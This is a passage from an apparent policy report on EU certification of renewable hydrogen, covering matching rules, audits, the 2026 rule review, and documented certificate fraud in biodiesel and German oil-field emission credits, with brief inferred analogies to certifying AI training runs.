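Neeft and Bolsman give the example of an electrolyser that makes 100 tonnes of hydrogen in a month with poor wind. It uses 5,040 MWh from its contracted wind farm and 560 MWh of ordinary grid power. The wind power yields 90 tonnes that qualify as renewable. The grid power counts as 40% renewable, because that was the renewable share of the country's electricity two years earlier, so 4 of the other 10 tonnes also qualify. The producer will probably have to sell the last 6 tonnes as "low-carbon hydrogen", a separate category.

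The 94 tonnes count only if the month's production also passes the emissions test. Compressors, fans and other equipment used another 150 MWh from the grid, bringing the total ordinary grid power to 710 MWh. If that power emitted 400 g of CO2 per kWh, as in the opening example, the total would be 284 tonnes of CO2, or 2.84 kg per kilogram of hydrogen. That is a saving of about 75% before counting water, chemicals and transport. If slightly weaker wind had pushed the plant's use of ordinary power above about 846 MWh, the saving would have dropped below 70%. None of that month's hydrogen would then have counted towards the targets, including the roughly 90% made with wind power.

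### How a producer gets certified

The European Commission leaves inspections of hydrogen plants to auditing firms called certification bodies. These firms work under contract to voluntary schemes, which are private certification systems that the Commission recognises after checking their rules against EU law. A national body separately accredits each firm. The producer chooses and pays both the scheme and the auditing firm, which creates a conflict of interest.

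Six schemes had applied for recognition by the start of 2025. The Commission recognised the first three, ISCC, CertifHy and REDcert, in December 2024. ISCC and REDcert already certified biofuels, a market with a history of fraud. The Hellesylt Hydrogen Hub in Norway, for example, recently received an ISCC certificate, according to *Norwegian Hellesylt Hub Secures RFNBO Certification for EU Markets* (Max, 2026). Although the schemes are called voluntary, a producer's hydrogen doesn't qualify without a certificate, as the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *How to obtain a certificate for your green hydrogen* points out. Traders, storage companies and users who own the hydrogen along the way need certificates too.

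Certification typically takes three to six months from when the producer hires the auditing firm, and most of the work is preparation. The producer has to describe the whole process in writing, list every meter with its serial number, and say who is responsible for each measurement and where the data are kept. One of its employees must calculate the emissions, to show that the company can do it. The renewable plant's owner must supply monthly or hourly production data, depending on which matching rule applies.

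The audit usually lasts one working day. The auditor looks at the meters and their calibration records, reads the power purchase agreement, checks the emissions calculation and may ask staff to log in to the GO registry. Problems are graded as minor, major or critical, and the company has to fix them to get or keep its certificate. The full audit report is confidential, but the scheme publishes a summary. The auditor returns every year, sometimes with an extra visit in the first year.

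Nobody from outside watches the plant between audits. The auditor mainly approves a system of records, and the company then writes its own certificates for individual sales. A training certificate could work the same way, though this is an inference from the hydrogen rules. Once a year, an auditor would inspect how a developer records its training runs, and the developer would issue a statement for each model. This would cost much less than having someone observe every run, but it would leave the developer in charge of the evidence for most of the year.

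Each sale comes with a proof of sustainability, a document that names the buyer and seller and gives the quantity and sustainability data. The producer must provide it within 30 days of delivering the hydrogen. To work out how many tonnes its proofs may cover, the producer keeps a mass balance, an account of all hydrogen made, bought and sold, including hydrogen that doesn't qualify. In the month with poor wind, the producer could issue proofs for at most 94 tonnes.

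*EU RFNBO Certification Compendium* (Altmann, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, describes the detailed rules. Each site must keep its own balance and settle it at least every three months. To carry unsold claims into the next period, a company must have enough hydrogen in stock to cover them. Producers must also divide losses proportionally among the categories of hydrogen. If 2 of the 100 tonnes leaked, the producer would have to take 2% off each category, rather than count the whole loss as dirty hydrogen, and could sell about 92 tonnes as qualifying.

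Unlike a GO, a proof of sustainability can't be sold separately from the product. Producers still use contracts and certificates to show that the electricity behind the hydrogen is renewable, but the rules limit when and where it can be generated.

The producer must also cancel the GOs for the electricity it uses. If its supplier had sold those GOs abroad, as happened in Iceland, the producer could not get its hydrogen certified, because the auditor would ask to see the cancellations. So GOs are still needed to guard against double counting, even though they aren't enough to show that the hydrogen is clean.

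Hydrogen can also have its own GOs, which could allow a second claim on the same kilogram. In 2025, the Commission had still not decided how these GOs should relate to proofs of sustainability. Auditors are meant to compare the records when a producer uses more than one certification system. For example, the producer in the month with poor wind can't sell 94 tonnes as qualifying under one scheme and the other 6 as renewable under another.

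Every proof of sustainability is eventually supposed to go into a central EU register called the Union Database, and auditors will treat discrepancies between the database and a company's books as a serious fault. According to Altmann and colleagues, the database was running for biofuels in February 2026 but not yet for RFNBOs.

### What was difficult in practice

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency tested the system under draft rules before the first schemes were recognised. It ran six pilot audits in 2022 and another project with a pre-certification audit in 2024. These audits are too few to show how often producers fail, but Neeft and Bolsman's guide usefully describes what producers found difficult.

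Certification required more paperwork than some companies expected. A producer can meet all the requirements on electricity, emissions and traceability and still be refused a certificate because it has not documented its procedures. The auditor needs this documentation because one visit a year provides little other evidence. Written procedures also let the system keep running after the employee who set it up leaves.

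Proving that something had not happened was harder. Under the additionality rules, the wind farm must not have received a subsidy. At least one scheme suggested that producers supply an official list of subsidised plants and show that theirs wasn't on it. The agency concluded that nobody could compile such a list in the Netherlands, since no database identified every renewable plant. Instead, it offered to take a plant's details from an auditor and check whether the plant had received money from any of the schemes it runs.

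This solution depends on there being an institution that knows the answer. The agency can vouch for the absence of a subsidy because it paid the subsidies. A claim that a model's training data contained no pirated books is also a claim about an absence, but there is no equivalent organisation that an auditor could ask. (The comparison is again an inference.)

Another exception lets an electrolyser qualify by using power at times when the grid operator would otherwise turn down wind farms. It proved unusable because the Dutch grid operator, TenneT, did not provide the evidence that an auditor would need.

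Altmann and colleagues' case studies cover two planned plants, one in India and one in Colombia, that would make ammonia from hydrogen for export to Europe. Consultants compared the plans with the EU's rules rather than auditing working plants.

The Indian developer had underestimated how much data the emissions calculation required, so the consultants had to ask for 11 further kinds of information, including water supply, chemicals, leaks of hydrogen and ammonia, and electricity use at the ports. Where the developer had no data, the consultants used documented assumptions. They calculated an emissions saving of 86%, well above the threshold. Transport, which a calculation that stopped at the factory gate would have left out, accounted for about 12 g of the roughly 13 g/MJ of emissions, mostly because of the heavy fuel oil that the ship would burn.

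The consultants also noticed that the electrolyser was supposed to run for many hours on 100% renewable power. They wanted an explanation, such as a battery, because sun and wind aren't always available. An outsider can test a claim this way without having seen the production, by checking whether figures that look fine separately are consistent with each other.

The developer in Colombia did not understand the additionality rule and planned to buy power from a small hydropower plant that opened in 1986. The transitional exemption would allow this until 2038 if the hydrogen plant started before 2028. After that, the developer would have to find another source or spend more than 30% of the cost of a comparable new plant on rebuilding the dam's equipment. The developer also had no complete system for tracing the product and no plan for getting data to auditors.

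The Colombian ammonia could therefore get the same EU status as ammonia made with a new wind farm's electricity, although only the wind farm would have added renewable power to the grid. A buyer who cares about the difference would need more information than the label provides.

Some definitions also work poorly outside the places they were written for. At a GIZ workshop in Brazil, participants objected to the formula for a zone's renewable share. Imported renewable electricity increases the denominator but not the numerator, so a region such as southern Brazil looks less renewable because it imports clean power from its neighbours.

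### Monthly and hourly matching

The most disputed condition is the change from monthly to hourly matching in 2030. An invented example shows why it matters.

A 10 MW wind farm runs at full power for half the hours of a 30-day month and produces nothing in the other half, generating 3,600 MWh in total. A 5 MW electrolyser runs continuously all month and also uses 3,600 MWh, enough to make about 65 tonnes of hydrogen. Under monthly matching, all the hydrogen qualifies because the two totals are equal.

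But during the calm hours, the electrolyser used 1,800 MWh that the wind farm didn't generate. Other power stations supplied it, and the wind farm made up for it by sending 1,800 MWh of surplus to the grid when it was windy. Suppose the plants that supplied the calm hours emitted 800 g of CO2 per kWh, while the surplus wind power displaced only 200 g per kWh because other wind farms were already running. The calm hours then added 1,440 tonnes of CO2 and the surplus avoided 360 tonnes, for a net increase of 1,080 tonnes. That is more than 16 kg of CO2 per kilogram of hydrogen, which is higher than the emissions from making it from gas.

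Under hourly matching, only the hydrogen made during the windy hours, about 33 tonnes, would qualify. The operator could shut down in calm weather, add a battery, contract with more wind and solar farms, or sell the rest without RFNBO status.

The environmental group Bellona's *Evidence for an Effective RFNBO Review* cites a study by Zeyen and colleagues (2024) that used a model of the whole electricity system to study Germany in 2030. Without temporal matching, emissions were about 10 to 30 kg of CO2 higher per kilogram of hydrogen than with hourly matching. Even an increase of 10 kg would cancel most of the emissions benefit of replacing hydrogen made from gas.

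Bellona uses this figure to defend hourly matching, but it describes what happens without any matching. Monthly matching should do less harm, because the operator can't count solar power generated in June toward electricity used in December. How much less depends on the electricity system. In the invented example, monthly matching would do no harm if the grid's emissions were the same in calm and windy hours.

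The estimated cost of the rules is fairly low. Bellona cites two 2025 studies which found that additionality, temporal matching and the location rule together add about €0.30 to €0.35 to the cost of a kilogram of hydrogen. If the German emissions estimate applied to the same hydrogen, the rules would avoid CO2 at a cost of roughly €10 to €35 a tonne. This calculation is rough because it combines studies with different assumptions, but it suggests that the rules are reasonable value for money.

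According to Bellona, though, most of the cost tends to come from the last 10% or so of matching, when renewable power is scarce and electricity is most expensive. A producer who needs to run around the clock can therefore face a much higher cost than the system average. Bellona responds that producers don't have to qualify in every hour and can sell the rest of their hydrogen as low-carbon if it meets the 70% test.

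### The 2026 review

The hydrogen industry has grown much more slowly than the EU planned. *EU's Hydrogen Production Capacity Falls Short of 2030 Goals, Warns ACER* (Martin, 2026) cites figures from the EU agency for energy regulators showing that operating capacity reached 0.49 gigawatts in 2025, less than 2% of the 30 to 58 gigawatts targeted for 2030.

The law requires the Commission to assess the rules by July 2028. On 22 April 2026, the Commission announced an earlier "targeted revision". Hydrogen Europe (2026) and other industry signatories welcomed the decision in a July letter. Governments had also pushed for it. Capstone's *The European Commission's Hydrogen Pivot*, a consultancy analysis, describes Germany as the most active, with a 2025 proposal to extend the transition periods for additionality and hourly matching. France, the Netherlands and Denmark also asked for changes, and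 the Dutch and Danish governments were concerned about how the location rule affects offshore projects.

Eurogas wants the EU to postpone additionality and hourly matching until 2035 and to permanently exempt projects that start before then. It argues that contracts with new, unsubsidised plants are scarce and expensive, and that owners of renewable plants typically want a commitment of around 15 years. The 36-month limit is also awkward because a wind or solar farm can take less than two years to build, while a hydrogen plant can take three or four. Hourly matching would also leave expensive electrolysers idle when there isn't enough wind or sun.

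Bellona replies that there is no robust evidence that the rules are the main obstacle. More than 40 project developers told researchers that policy uncertainty and a lack of buyers were about as important as the price gap. The largest winner in the EU's second round of hydrogen subsidies pulled out because of pipeline delays. Producers who have already signed contracts to comply would lose out if competitors could use cheaper electricity. Eurogas accepts this point and suggests compensating those producers.

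The price gap seems to be a better measure of the problem than either side's list of obstacles. Eurogas cites the regulators' estimate that RFNBO hydrogen costs about €8 per kilogram, compared with just over €2 for conventional hydrogen. If the rules add €0.30 to €0.35, abolishing them would close only about a twentieth of the gap. That could rescue a few nearly viable projects, but it would not produce the industry the EU planned.

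The damage from looser rules would also be small at first, because there are so few electrolysers. The lifetime exemption is more worrying, because a plant that opened in 2034 could keep using electricity from old dams, or running on calm nights, into the 2050s. A shorter delay with a fixed end date would give early projects some relief without exempting them for life.

Critics of the review also object to its timing. In a February 2026 letter published by Transport & Environment (2026), environmental groups and fuel producers asked the Commission not to reopen the rules until it had finished its own study of their effects. EDF Europe's *Evidence First* argues for keeping the 2028 date because investors need stable rules. According to Capstone, the Commission planned no public consultation on the revised rules, which makes it more likely that governments and companies will settle technical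 details in private.

The law firm CMS wrote in *The European Union and Austria's Hydrogen Push* that a proposal could come before the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

The targets that give the certificate its value are also uncertain. If no buyer needed the certificate, few producers would go through an annual audit to get it. *The EU's Leaked Hydrogen Rethink Is More Important Than The Lower Target* (Barnard, 2026) describes a leaked Commission paper whose preferred option would replace binding national RFNBO targets after 2030 with a non-binding target for the whole EU. A week later, 170 companies urged the Commission to keep the binding targets, according to *Industry calls to keep binding RFNBO hydrogen targets*, Damerell's (2026) report for the Hydrogen Council.

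### Australia and the United States

In Australia, a government agency, the Clean Energy Regulator, runs a national Guarantee of Origin scheme under a 2024 law. The scheme opened to hydrogen producers in November 2025. Its certificates hold more information than a European GO. They state the emissions from making the hydrogen, and buyers or governments can decide what level is acceptable. A separate certificate for renewable electricity records the hour of generation, so buyers can match their electricity use to generation by the hour.

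The Australian scheme measures emissions without setting a pass mark. An EU producer with a 69% emissions saving fails and one with a 71% saving passes, while Australian certificates would show that the two are almost the same. The Australian government still sets a limit for its tax incentive, which from July 2027 will pay A$2 per kilogram for renewable hydrogen with production emissions of no more than 0.6 kg of CO2 equivalent per kilogram.

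The United States attached its conditions to a tax credit instead of creating a label. The credit, introduced in 2022, is worth up to $3 per kilogram for the cleanest hydrogen and nothing for hydrogen that causes more than 4 kg of emissions per kilogram. The Treasury's final rules of January 2025 resemble the EU's. Producers who rely on electricity certificates generally need power from a plant in the same region that is no more than 36 months older than their own. They can match their electricity use to the plant's output by year through 2029 and must match it by hour from 2030.

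In July 2025, Congress limited the credit to plants whose construction begins before 2028, five years earlier than the original deadline.

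## Where have energy certificates been obtained by fraud, and how was it found out?

A hydrogen auditor who visits a plant once a year has to trust most of what the producer shows her, and producers sometimes lie. The most serious allegations so far come from two systems related to hydrogen certification and guarantees of origin (GOs). One certifies biodiesel made from waste, and the other gave oil companies credits for cutting emissions at oil fields. In both cases, the certificates were valuable and European authorities relied on paperwork for suspect production in China.

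Neither case appears to have led to a criminal conviction by early December 2026. There are allegations, findings by government agencies and a criminal investigation, and several of the companies involved deny wrongdoing.

### Fraud in guarantees of origin

The simplest way to cheat with GOs would be to burn a different fuel from the one declared. A power station registered for wood, for example, could burn coal and still collect GOs for renewable electricity. *Identification of the system management challenges for guarantees of origin* (Verwimp, Moody and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Commission, describes three layers of control against this. The issuing body registers the plant, ideally checking the details against its environmental licence and grid connection. A separate body measures the output, and an inspector visits to check that the data are accurate.

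Inspection is the check most likely to be missing. In 2020, AIB's rules required inspections of gas plants but let each issuing body decide whether to inspect electricity plants. Skipping inspections makes sense for a hydropower station in the mountains, which is expensive to reach and can't switch to fossil fuel. Verwimp and colleagues thought the risk might be greatest for heat, because a plant can often replace renewable fuel with fossil fuel easily. With biomethane, the producer is the only source of information on what went into the plant. When the researchers asked people in the industry how often plants should be inspected, even those doing the same job disagreed.

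Public cases of producers obtaining electricity GOs with false production data or a false registration are hard to find, and nobody seems to have published a count. The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that producers are honest. GOs have usually been cheap, which reduces the temptation to cheat, and the owner of a wind farm can't easily tamper with a meter that the grid operator reads. But an issuing body that rarely inspects plants would also miss some of the cheating. Öko-Institut's *Technical assistance to monitor the functioning of the guarantees of origin system* assessed the market on liquidity, harmonisation, stability, transparency, efficiency and responsiveness, without treating fraud as a separate category.

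More is known about attempts to use GOs for tax fraud. For example, a trader buys GOs worth €1 million from another EU country, free of value added tax (VAT) because the sale crosses a border. She sells them to a local company for €1 million plus 20% VAT, then disappears without paying the tax office the €200,000 she collected. The local company sells the GOs abroad, again without VAT, and reclaims the €200,000 it paid her. The tax office therefore refunds money it never received. In a "carousel", traders bring the same certificates back into the country and repeat the scheme.

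Certificates suit this fraud because traders can move huge volumes quickly without delivering any goods. Criminals had already used carbon allowances in the same way in 2008. The GOs themselves can be genuine, so detection depends on noticing odd trading rather than inspecting wind farms. AIB set up a fraud prevention task force in 2018, and its hub raises alarms based on trading activity. Verwimp and colleagues kept the responses to their consultation on financial fraud confidential, so outsiders have little idea how common it is.

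According to VATupdate, the Netherlands acted after the industry and other countries' tax authorities tipped it off about attempted fraud. Since January 2020, when one company supplies GOs to another in the Netherlands, the buyer, not the seller, has had to account for the VAT, whichever country issued the GOs. The trader in the example would never receive the €200,000, so she could not steal it, and nobody would have to identify her as a fraudster. Germany extended its own version of the rule to GOs on the same date, according to BDEW's *Umsatzsteuerliche Behandlung von Emissions-, Gas- und Elektrizitätszertifikaten und weiteren Nachweisinstrumenten*.

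Thieves could also break into a registry and take certificates from other people's accounts, as happened with the EU's carbon allowances. Silicon UK reported that the EU closed its national carbon registries in 2011 after thieves stole 475,000 allowances, about two months after the theft of 1.6 million from Romania's registry. Fourteen of the 27 registries needed better security to meet minimum standards. No comparable theft of GOs seems to have become public.

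### Why relabelled palm oil pays

The reward for lying is much larger with biodiesel. EU countries have targets for renewable energy in transport, and fuel made from certain wastes, such as used cooking oil, counts towards them at twice its energy content. This rule is meant to encourage companies to use waste instead of crops.

An invented example shows what the label is worth. Fossil diesel costs €600 a tonne and palm biodiesel costs €1,000. (The example treats a tonne of each fuel as containing the same energy.) A fuel supplier needs two tonnes' worth of credit towards its target. It could buy two tonnes of palm biodiesel for €2,000. Alternatively, it could buy one tonne of waste biodiesel, which counts twice, and one tonne of fossil diesel. If P is the price of palm biodiesel and F the price of fossil diesel, the most it would pay for the tonne of waste biodiesel is:

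2P − F

This comes to €1,400. Someone who relabels palm biodiesel as waste biodiesel can therefore earn up to €400 more per tonne without changing the fuel. That extra income depends on the double counting, which Germany has decided to end. OFI Magazine's *Germany and Netherlands consider policy shifts that could reshape European biodiesel demand* describes the decision as removing a significant incentive to make biodiesel from used cooking oil. The decision also removes the same incentive to pass off other biodiesel as made from used cooking oil.

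A buyer can't easily detect the switch, because used cooking oil may itself be palm oil. But a large fraud can show up in the totals. Suppose restaurants in a region discard a million tonnes of oil a year and collectors can recover at most half of it. If exporters sell 800,000 tonnes with certificates, at least 300,000 tonnes must be something else. Similar arithmetic exposed the double claiming in Iceland.

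This test can miss a modest fraud because it depends on an estimate of how much waste people collect. It also can't identify the false batches, because each has a valid certificate.

### The inquiry into Chinese biodiesel

On 28 March 2023, Germany's environment ministry told the European Commission about allegations that exporters in China had passed off other biodiesel as fuel made from waste. Germany named four auditing firms and reported more suspected cases in May. The auditors had worked under ISCC, one of the voluntary schemes that also certify hydrogen. These details come from the Commission's draft decision, reproduced in Europalov's *Fornybardirektivet 2018 om økt bruk av fornybar energi (RED II)* (2025). The decision gives no source for the original allegations.

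Germany had to go to the Commission because EU law bars a member state from demanding further evidence that a batch of fuel meets the sustainability criteria once a recognised scheme has certified it. The state can only ask the Commission to examine the case and, if the Commission agrees, require more evidence from suppliers. The rule spares honest companies from proving the same thing in 27 countries, but it also means that all 27 have to accept a certificate that one scheme issued by mistake, unless the Commission steps in.

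The Commission collected audit reports from ISCC and reports of "integrity audits", in which ISCC checks its auditors' work. It could only obtain records from April 2022 onwards, when its current recognition of ISCC took effect, so the inquiry could not establish how long any relabelling had been going on.

In March 2025, while the inquiry was still open, people in the industry said that an EU committee was drafting a much tougher response, which would let countries refuse ISCC certificates for waste-based biofuels for two and a half years. Argus' *ISCC aware EU mulling certification recognition* (2025) reports ISCC's reply that the plan had no legal basis and singled it out unfairly. ISCC also warned that other schemes could not replace it and that fuel companies would struggle to meet their targets. A biodiesel industry association said a suspension would affect thousands of companies.

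The Commission confirmed that the committee had met but said it had not decided anything. After meeting Commission officials in April, ISCC said the committee had not voted and had mainly discussed certification in general. ISCC also said it had been working with the Commission since 2024 on a plan for stricter checks, according to Biofuels Digest's *ISCC clarifies EU investigations* (2025).

ISCC had an interest in opposing the suspension, but its warning about the gap was probably realistic. A certification scheme can be difficult to suspend once most buyers depend on it, as is the case with Norway in the GO market.

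The Commission closed the inquiry in July 2025. It found "serious irregularities" in the work of ISCC and the auditing firms, but could not conclude with certainty that anyone had committed fraud or broken the sustainability rules. It also could not conclude that the fuel had met those rules. It allowed, but did not require, Germany to demand more evidence from suppliers of the suspect biodiesel.

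More than two years after Germany's first notification, the Commission accepted that companies had probably already sold the fuel or counted it towards their targets, so nobody could verify it any longer. Where ISCC found irregularities, it had withdrawn companies' certificates, which stopped them from certifying future fuel. But it had not invalidated the documents for the batches they had already sold, so that fuel kept its status.

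The Commission's inquiry neither confirmed fraud nor cleared the exporters, and the weak audits don't prove that they cheated. In May 2025, Germany was still pressing the Commission to gather all the evidence, according to ENGINE's *Germany urges deeper probe into fraudulent biofuel supply chains in China* (2025). By then, though, better evidence would have required samples or site visits from the time of production.

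A separate trade investigation produced a faster result. In December 2023 the Commission began examining whether Chinese companies were selling biodiesel in the EU at unfairly low prices, and by early 2025 it had imposed a definitive anti-dumping duty. The duty made the imports less attractive whether or not the labels were true, so it also affects exporters who labelled their fuel correctly.

Though this is an inference, a training certificate would be easier to investigate than a biodiesel certificate in one way, because a developer can keep a copy of a model's weights for years, whereas fuel is burned. But an investigator would also need the training records, which a dishonest developer could delete.

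### Why this matters for hydrogen

The Commission recognised ISCC for hydrogen while the inquiry into ISCC's biodiesel audits was still open. Certification works in much the same way for both fuels. The legal procedure Germany used covers renewable fuels generally, so a country that suspected false hydrogen certificates could request the same kind of inquiry and might wait as long.

Hydrogen is better protected against relabelling than used cooking oil, whose collectors may have only receipts. An auditor can compare a hydrogen producer's records with meter readings from a named wind farm and with cancelled guarantees of origin, and the producer doesn't control all of that evidence.

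Hydrogen producers could be more tempted to cheat, however. At the prices Eurogas cites, a producer who passed off conventional hydrogen as renewable could gain almost €6 per kilogram if the buyer paid the full difference. The risk seems highest for imports such as ammonia, where the meters, the grid operator and the auditors may all be outside Europe. This report has no public evidence that hydrogen producers have done this, and few plants are operating so far.

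### Germany's credits for cutting emissions at oil fields

In the second case, oil companies in Germany had to reduce the greenhouse gas emissions of their fuels. From 2020 they could meet part of this requirement with upstream emission reduction (UER) credits, each for one tonne of CO2 equivalent cut before oil reaches a refinery. A typical project collected gas that an oil field would otherwise have burned off in a flare.

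Only new projects qualified, because paying for existing equipment would not reduce emissions. The additionality rule for hydrogen has the same purpose. To get credits for an old installation, a company had to persuade the German Environment Agency that the installation was new.

The agency relied on private auditing firms to check this. Its president told the German broadcaster DW that the three employees who handled the projects could not review them all. The agency approved 66 projects in China without visiting them.

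DW's *How a Chinese firm ran a billion-euro carbon credit scam* (2024), an investigation with the broadcaster ZDF, describes one project that was supposed to cut emissions by more than 120,000 tonnes by collecting gas at an oil field in Xinjiang. According to the project documents, construction began in September 2020, but a satellite image from March 2019 shows the site already built, including the gas tanks that the documents described as new. The biofuel company Verbio bought the project's credits in 2023 and resold them, believing that government approval made the deal safe.

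The journalists judged at least 16 projects to be very probably fraudulent. Almost all followed the same pattern and had close links to one consultancy, Beijing Karbon, which did not respond to DW's questions. DW estimated that the credits from the suspected fraud were worth around €1 billion, but no court has confirmed that figure.

### How the scheme came to light

The agency received the first allegation in August 2023 at the earliest, about three years after the scheme started, according to the German government's reply to questions from opposition members of parliament (Bundesregierung, *Mutmaßlicher Betrug bei Fake-Klimaprojekten in China*, 2024). DW reports that insiders in the Chinese carbon market wrote to the agency and accused auditors of colluding with Beijing Karbon. The agency then examined more precise satellite images and hired a law firm, which sent investigators to China.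 By autumn 2024 the lawyers considered 45 of the 66 projects suspicious.

Some of the satellite images of the oil field were taken in 2019, before a company falsely claimed the field was empty. An auditor could have looked for such an image in 2020, before the agency issued any credits. However, the agency warned that satellite images were often not enough to prove misuse. They can show that a tank exists, but an investigator may need to visit the site to find out what the tank contains and who controls it.

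Asking to visit was itself a useful test. The German Environment Agency asked the sponsors of 21 projects for permission, and only five agreed without restrictions. In *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*, the agency's president called refusal a very strong indication that sponsors were unwilling to meet their obligations or lacked control over their projects. A sponsor that couldn't let inspectors in because it lacked control over an oil field wasn't necessarily committing fraud, but the rules required that control, so either explanation was a reason to withhold the credits.

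Seven of these sponsors withdrew their applications for 2023 credits after the agency confronted them with inconsistencies and threatened an inspection. The agency rejected an eighth application because the project had started too early. The withdrawals and the rejection kept credits for about 215,000 tonnes off the market. These were administrative outcomes, and only the rejection was based on a stated breach of the rules.

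In September 2024, Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 managers and employees of the auditing firms, who were suspected of jointly committing commercial fraud by deceiving the agency about whether projects existed or qualified for credits. DW reported that investigators had searched Verico SCE and Müller-BBM Cert, which audited most of the projects, and TÜV Rheinland, which audited two of those that DW thought were fraudulent. Verico said it had no reason to doubt its work, Müller-BBM Cert said it was sure its employees had committed no crime, and TÜV Rheinland said it was investigating.

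A carbon market expert told DW that the concentration of projects around one consultancy and the same few auditors should have raised suspicion immediately. The agency could have checked for this easily because it already had the names. The check wouldn't have proved fraud, since a specialised market may have only a few competent auditors, but it could have helped three overworked employees decide where to look first.

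### Why early detection mattered

By November 2024 the agency had issued almost 6.9 million UER credits for projects worldwide, and oil companies had already used 6.6 million (96%) of them. German law generally protects someone who relied in good faith on an official decision, so to cancel a used credit, the authorities would normally have to show that the oil company knew the credit was unlawful or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

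For the 45 suspect projects, the agency had issued credits for about 2.6 million tonnes, which it might be able to reclaim, and had not yet issued credits for about 1.3 million more. It later revoked credits from 30 of the Chinese projects. A revocation is an administrative act and doesn't establish that any particular person committed fraud.

Sponsors had also paid security deposits, which the state could keep if credits proved false and the sponsor did not replace them. Until December 2023 the agency based the deposit on the sponsor's own estimate of the credits' market value, with a minimum of €15 per tonne. Most sponsors named a much higher price, but it was odd to let a company that might cheat help set its own penalty. In January 2024 the agency raised the minimum to €100. By November it had kept no deposits, because it had not completed the checks the law required.

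The same problem could arise with AI models. If a developer used a false training certificate to sell a model, customers might have built products on it by the time anyone discovered the fraud. A deposit would at least leave some money to compensate them, provided the developer didn't choose the amount.

### What has changed since

Germany first tried to repair the UER scheme. New rules in 2024 required one firm to approve a project's plan and a different firm to verify its results. At least two people had to attend each site inspection, and at least one of them had to be replaced for repeat inspections. The agency could also freeze an account quickly if it doubted that a project qualified.

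The government had meanwhile decided to close the scheme early. It stopped accepting new projects after 1 July 2024 and set 1 September 2025 as the last date for existing projects to earn credits. Closing it was probably sensible, because better audits of new projects would not have affected the 66 already approved.

Argus (2026) reported in August that Germany had sent the Commission a draft law that would allow biofuel sustainability certificates to be revoked retroactively after a fraud and would end the protection for buyers who acted in good faith. This would give buyers a strong reason to investigate their suppliers, but it could also punish a company like Verbio, which says it trusted an official approval.

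The German cabinet has since approved stricter inspections. Auditors who suspect a breach during a visit will have to send samples to an accredited laboratory, according to Biofuels International's *UFOP welcomes Cabinet's move to strengthen biofuel fraud prevention* (2026). From 2028, Germany's national accreditation body will also have to accredit the auditing firms. UFOP represents growers of oil crops, who compete with imported waste fuels, so it has reason to welcome stricter checks. Still, compulsory samples would address a weakness in the Chinese inquiry, where the fuel had gone before anyone could test it.

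The European Commission planned to finish revising its certification rules in early 2026. It is also relying on the Union Database, which records batches of fuel and their sustainability data as they pass between companies. If a collector registers 100 tonnes of used cooking oil, companies further along the chain should not be able to sell fuel as made from 120 tonnes.

The database doesn't show whether the collector's oil was really waste. If the first entry is false, every later company can record its purchases and sales correctly and still pass on the false claim. But the database could make fraud easier to spot, because officials could add up all the used cooking oil registered in a region and compare the total with what restaurants there could plausibly supply.

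That comparison needs nearly complete data, because while participation is optional, a fraudster can trade through companies that haven't joined the database. ISCC said in April 2025 that more than 90% of its users had joined. *Commission concludes examination of potential Chinese biofuel imports fraud*, a July 2025 Commission statement republished by EU Reporter, called mandatory use by all relevant businesses a precondition for the database's success. The Commission was still discussing the timetable with member states.

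## What can an auditor check, and does it matter who pays?

An auditor usually arrives after the energy has gone and has to work from records. How far she can trust a record depends mainly on who, besides the producer, would have had to help falsify it. By that standard, the best evidence is a sealed meter that a grid operator reads. Invoices come next, then the producer's mass-balance books, and last the producer's own declaration. (This ranking is an inference, as the energy rules don't set one out.)

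### How to cross-check each kind of evidence

A grid operator gains nothing from a false certificate, and a second organisation can still check its figures. In Cyprus, only some meter readings were automatic in 2023, and both the local grid operator and the high-voltage grid operator verified the rest, according to the German Environment Agency's *Summary of the evaluation of national systems for guarantees of origin*. A producer who wanted extra GOs would have had to get a false figure past both operators. An auditor can also do a cruder check by comparing reported output with the plant's capacity. A 10 MW wind farm can't generate more than 7,440 MWh in a 31-day month.

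An invoice is weaker evidence because a buyer and a seller can agree on a false one, but the other party should have a copy. Suppose a collector has an invoice for 500 litres of used cooking oil from a restaurant. The auditor can ask the restaurant for its copy and for its receipts for fresh oil. If the restaurant bought only 300 litres of fresh oil, it can't have supplied 500 litres of used oil.

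Producers keep their own mass-balance books, so the main outside check is to compare many companies' totals with an estimate of the supply. The European Court of Auditors (2023) cited an estimate that about 100,000 tonnes of used cooking oil were available in France each year. French biofuel producers used 172,979 tonnes in 2022. Only 14% of that oil, about 24,000 tonnes, came from French collectors, so the excess over the estimate isn't evidence of fraud in France, and most of the evidence an auditor would need is in other countries.

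Some figures from those countries look much worse. In 2023, ISCC certified 2.3 million tonnes of palm oil mill effluent, an oily waste water. That is about four times what the world could theoretically produce, according to James Cogan of the biofuel company Clonbio, quoted in ENGINE's *EU may push ISCC to suspend certifications in high-risk supply chains* (2025). Cogan suspects that ISCC certified some of the material several times. That can't be the whole explanation, because official statistics show that the EU and the UK used 1.8 million tonnes of fuel made from this waste, still about three times the theoretical output.

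An impossible total can also result from a clerical error. An anonymous source told ENGINE that import figures for Malta and Italy in 2022 were far too high because auditors had entered tonnes instead of litres. Someone has to check the individual entries to find the cause.

The weakest evidence is a producer's unsupported word. A farmer who grows crops for biofuel may have to declare, for example, that the field was not recently a wetland. An auditor could check this against an official map of wetlands, but the Court's earlier report, *The EU system for the certification of sustainable biofuels* (2016), found that France's map was unfinished. One scheme had extensive rules on wetlands that its auditors could not apply.

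### Who checks the auditors

The firms that certify biofuels and hydrogen answer to several organisations. A national accreditation body checks that a firm is competent, the voluntary scheme checks that it follows the scheme's rules, and governments can add their own requirements.

Accreditation bodies can also restrict what a certificate says. In February 2026, European Accreditation (2026), the association of these bodies, barred firms from mentioning on a certificate anything that the scheme's rules did not require them to check. For example, a food safety certificate can't state that a cheese comes from a protected region. Firms have until February 2029 to correct old certificates.

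Biofuels had a related problem. In 2016, three of the 19 recognised schemes did not check whether crops came from converted grassland that had been rich in species. The Commission had explicitly left this out of their recognition, but the European Court of Auditors found that authorities treated their certificates as covering all the sustainability criteria. A buyer could make the same mistake with a training certificate that covered compute and not data. (This is an inference from the biofuel case.)

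Germany's own requirements show how slow an extra layer can be. A firm that certifies electricity-based fuels for the German market can apply for recognition from the German Environment Agency. In March 2026, the agency still listed the recognition of TÜV SÜD, a large inspection company, as provisional, 13 months after that recognition began (*Erteilte Anerkennungen für Zertifizierungsstellen*, 2026).

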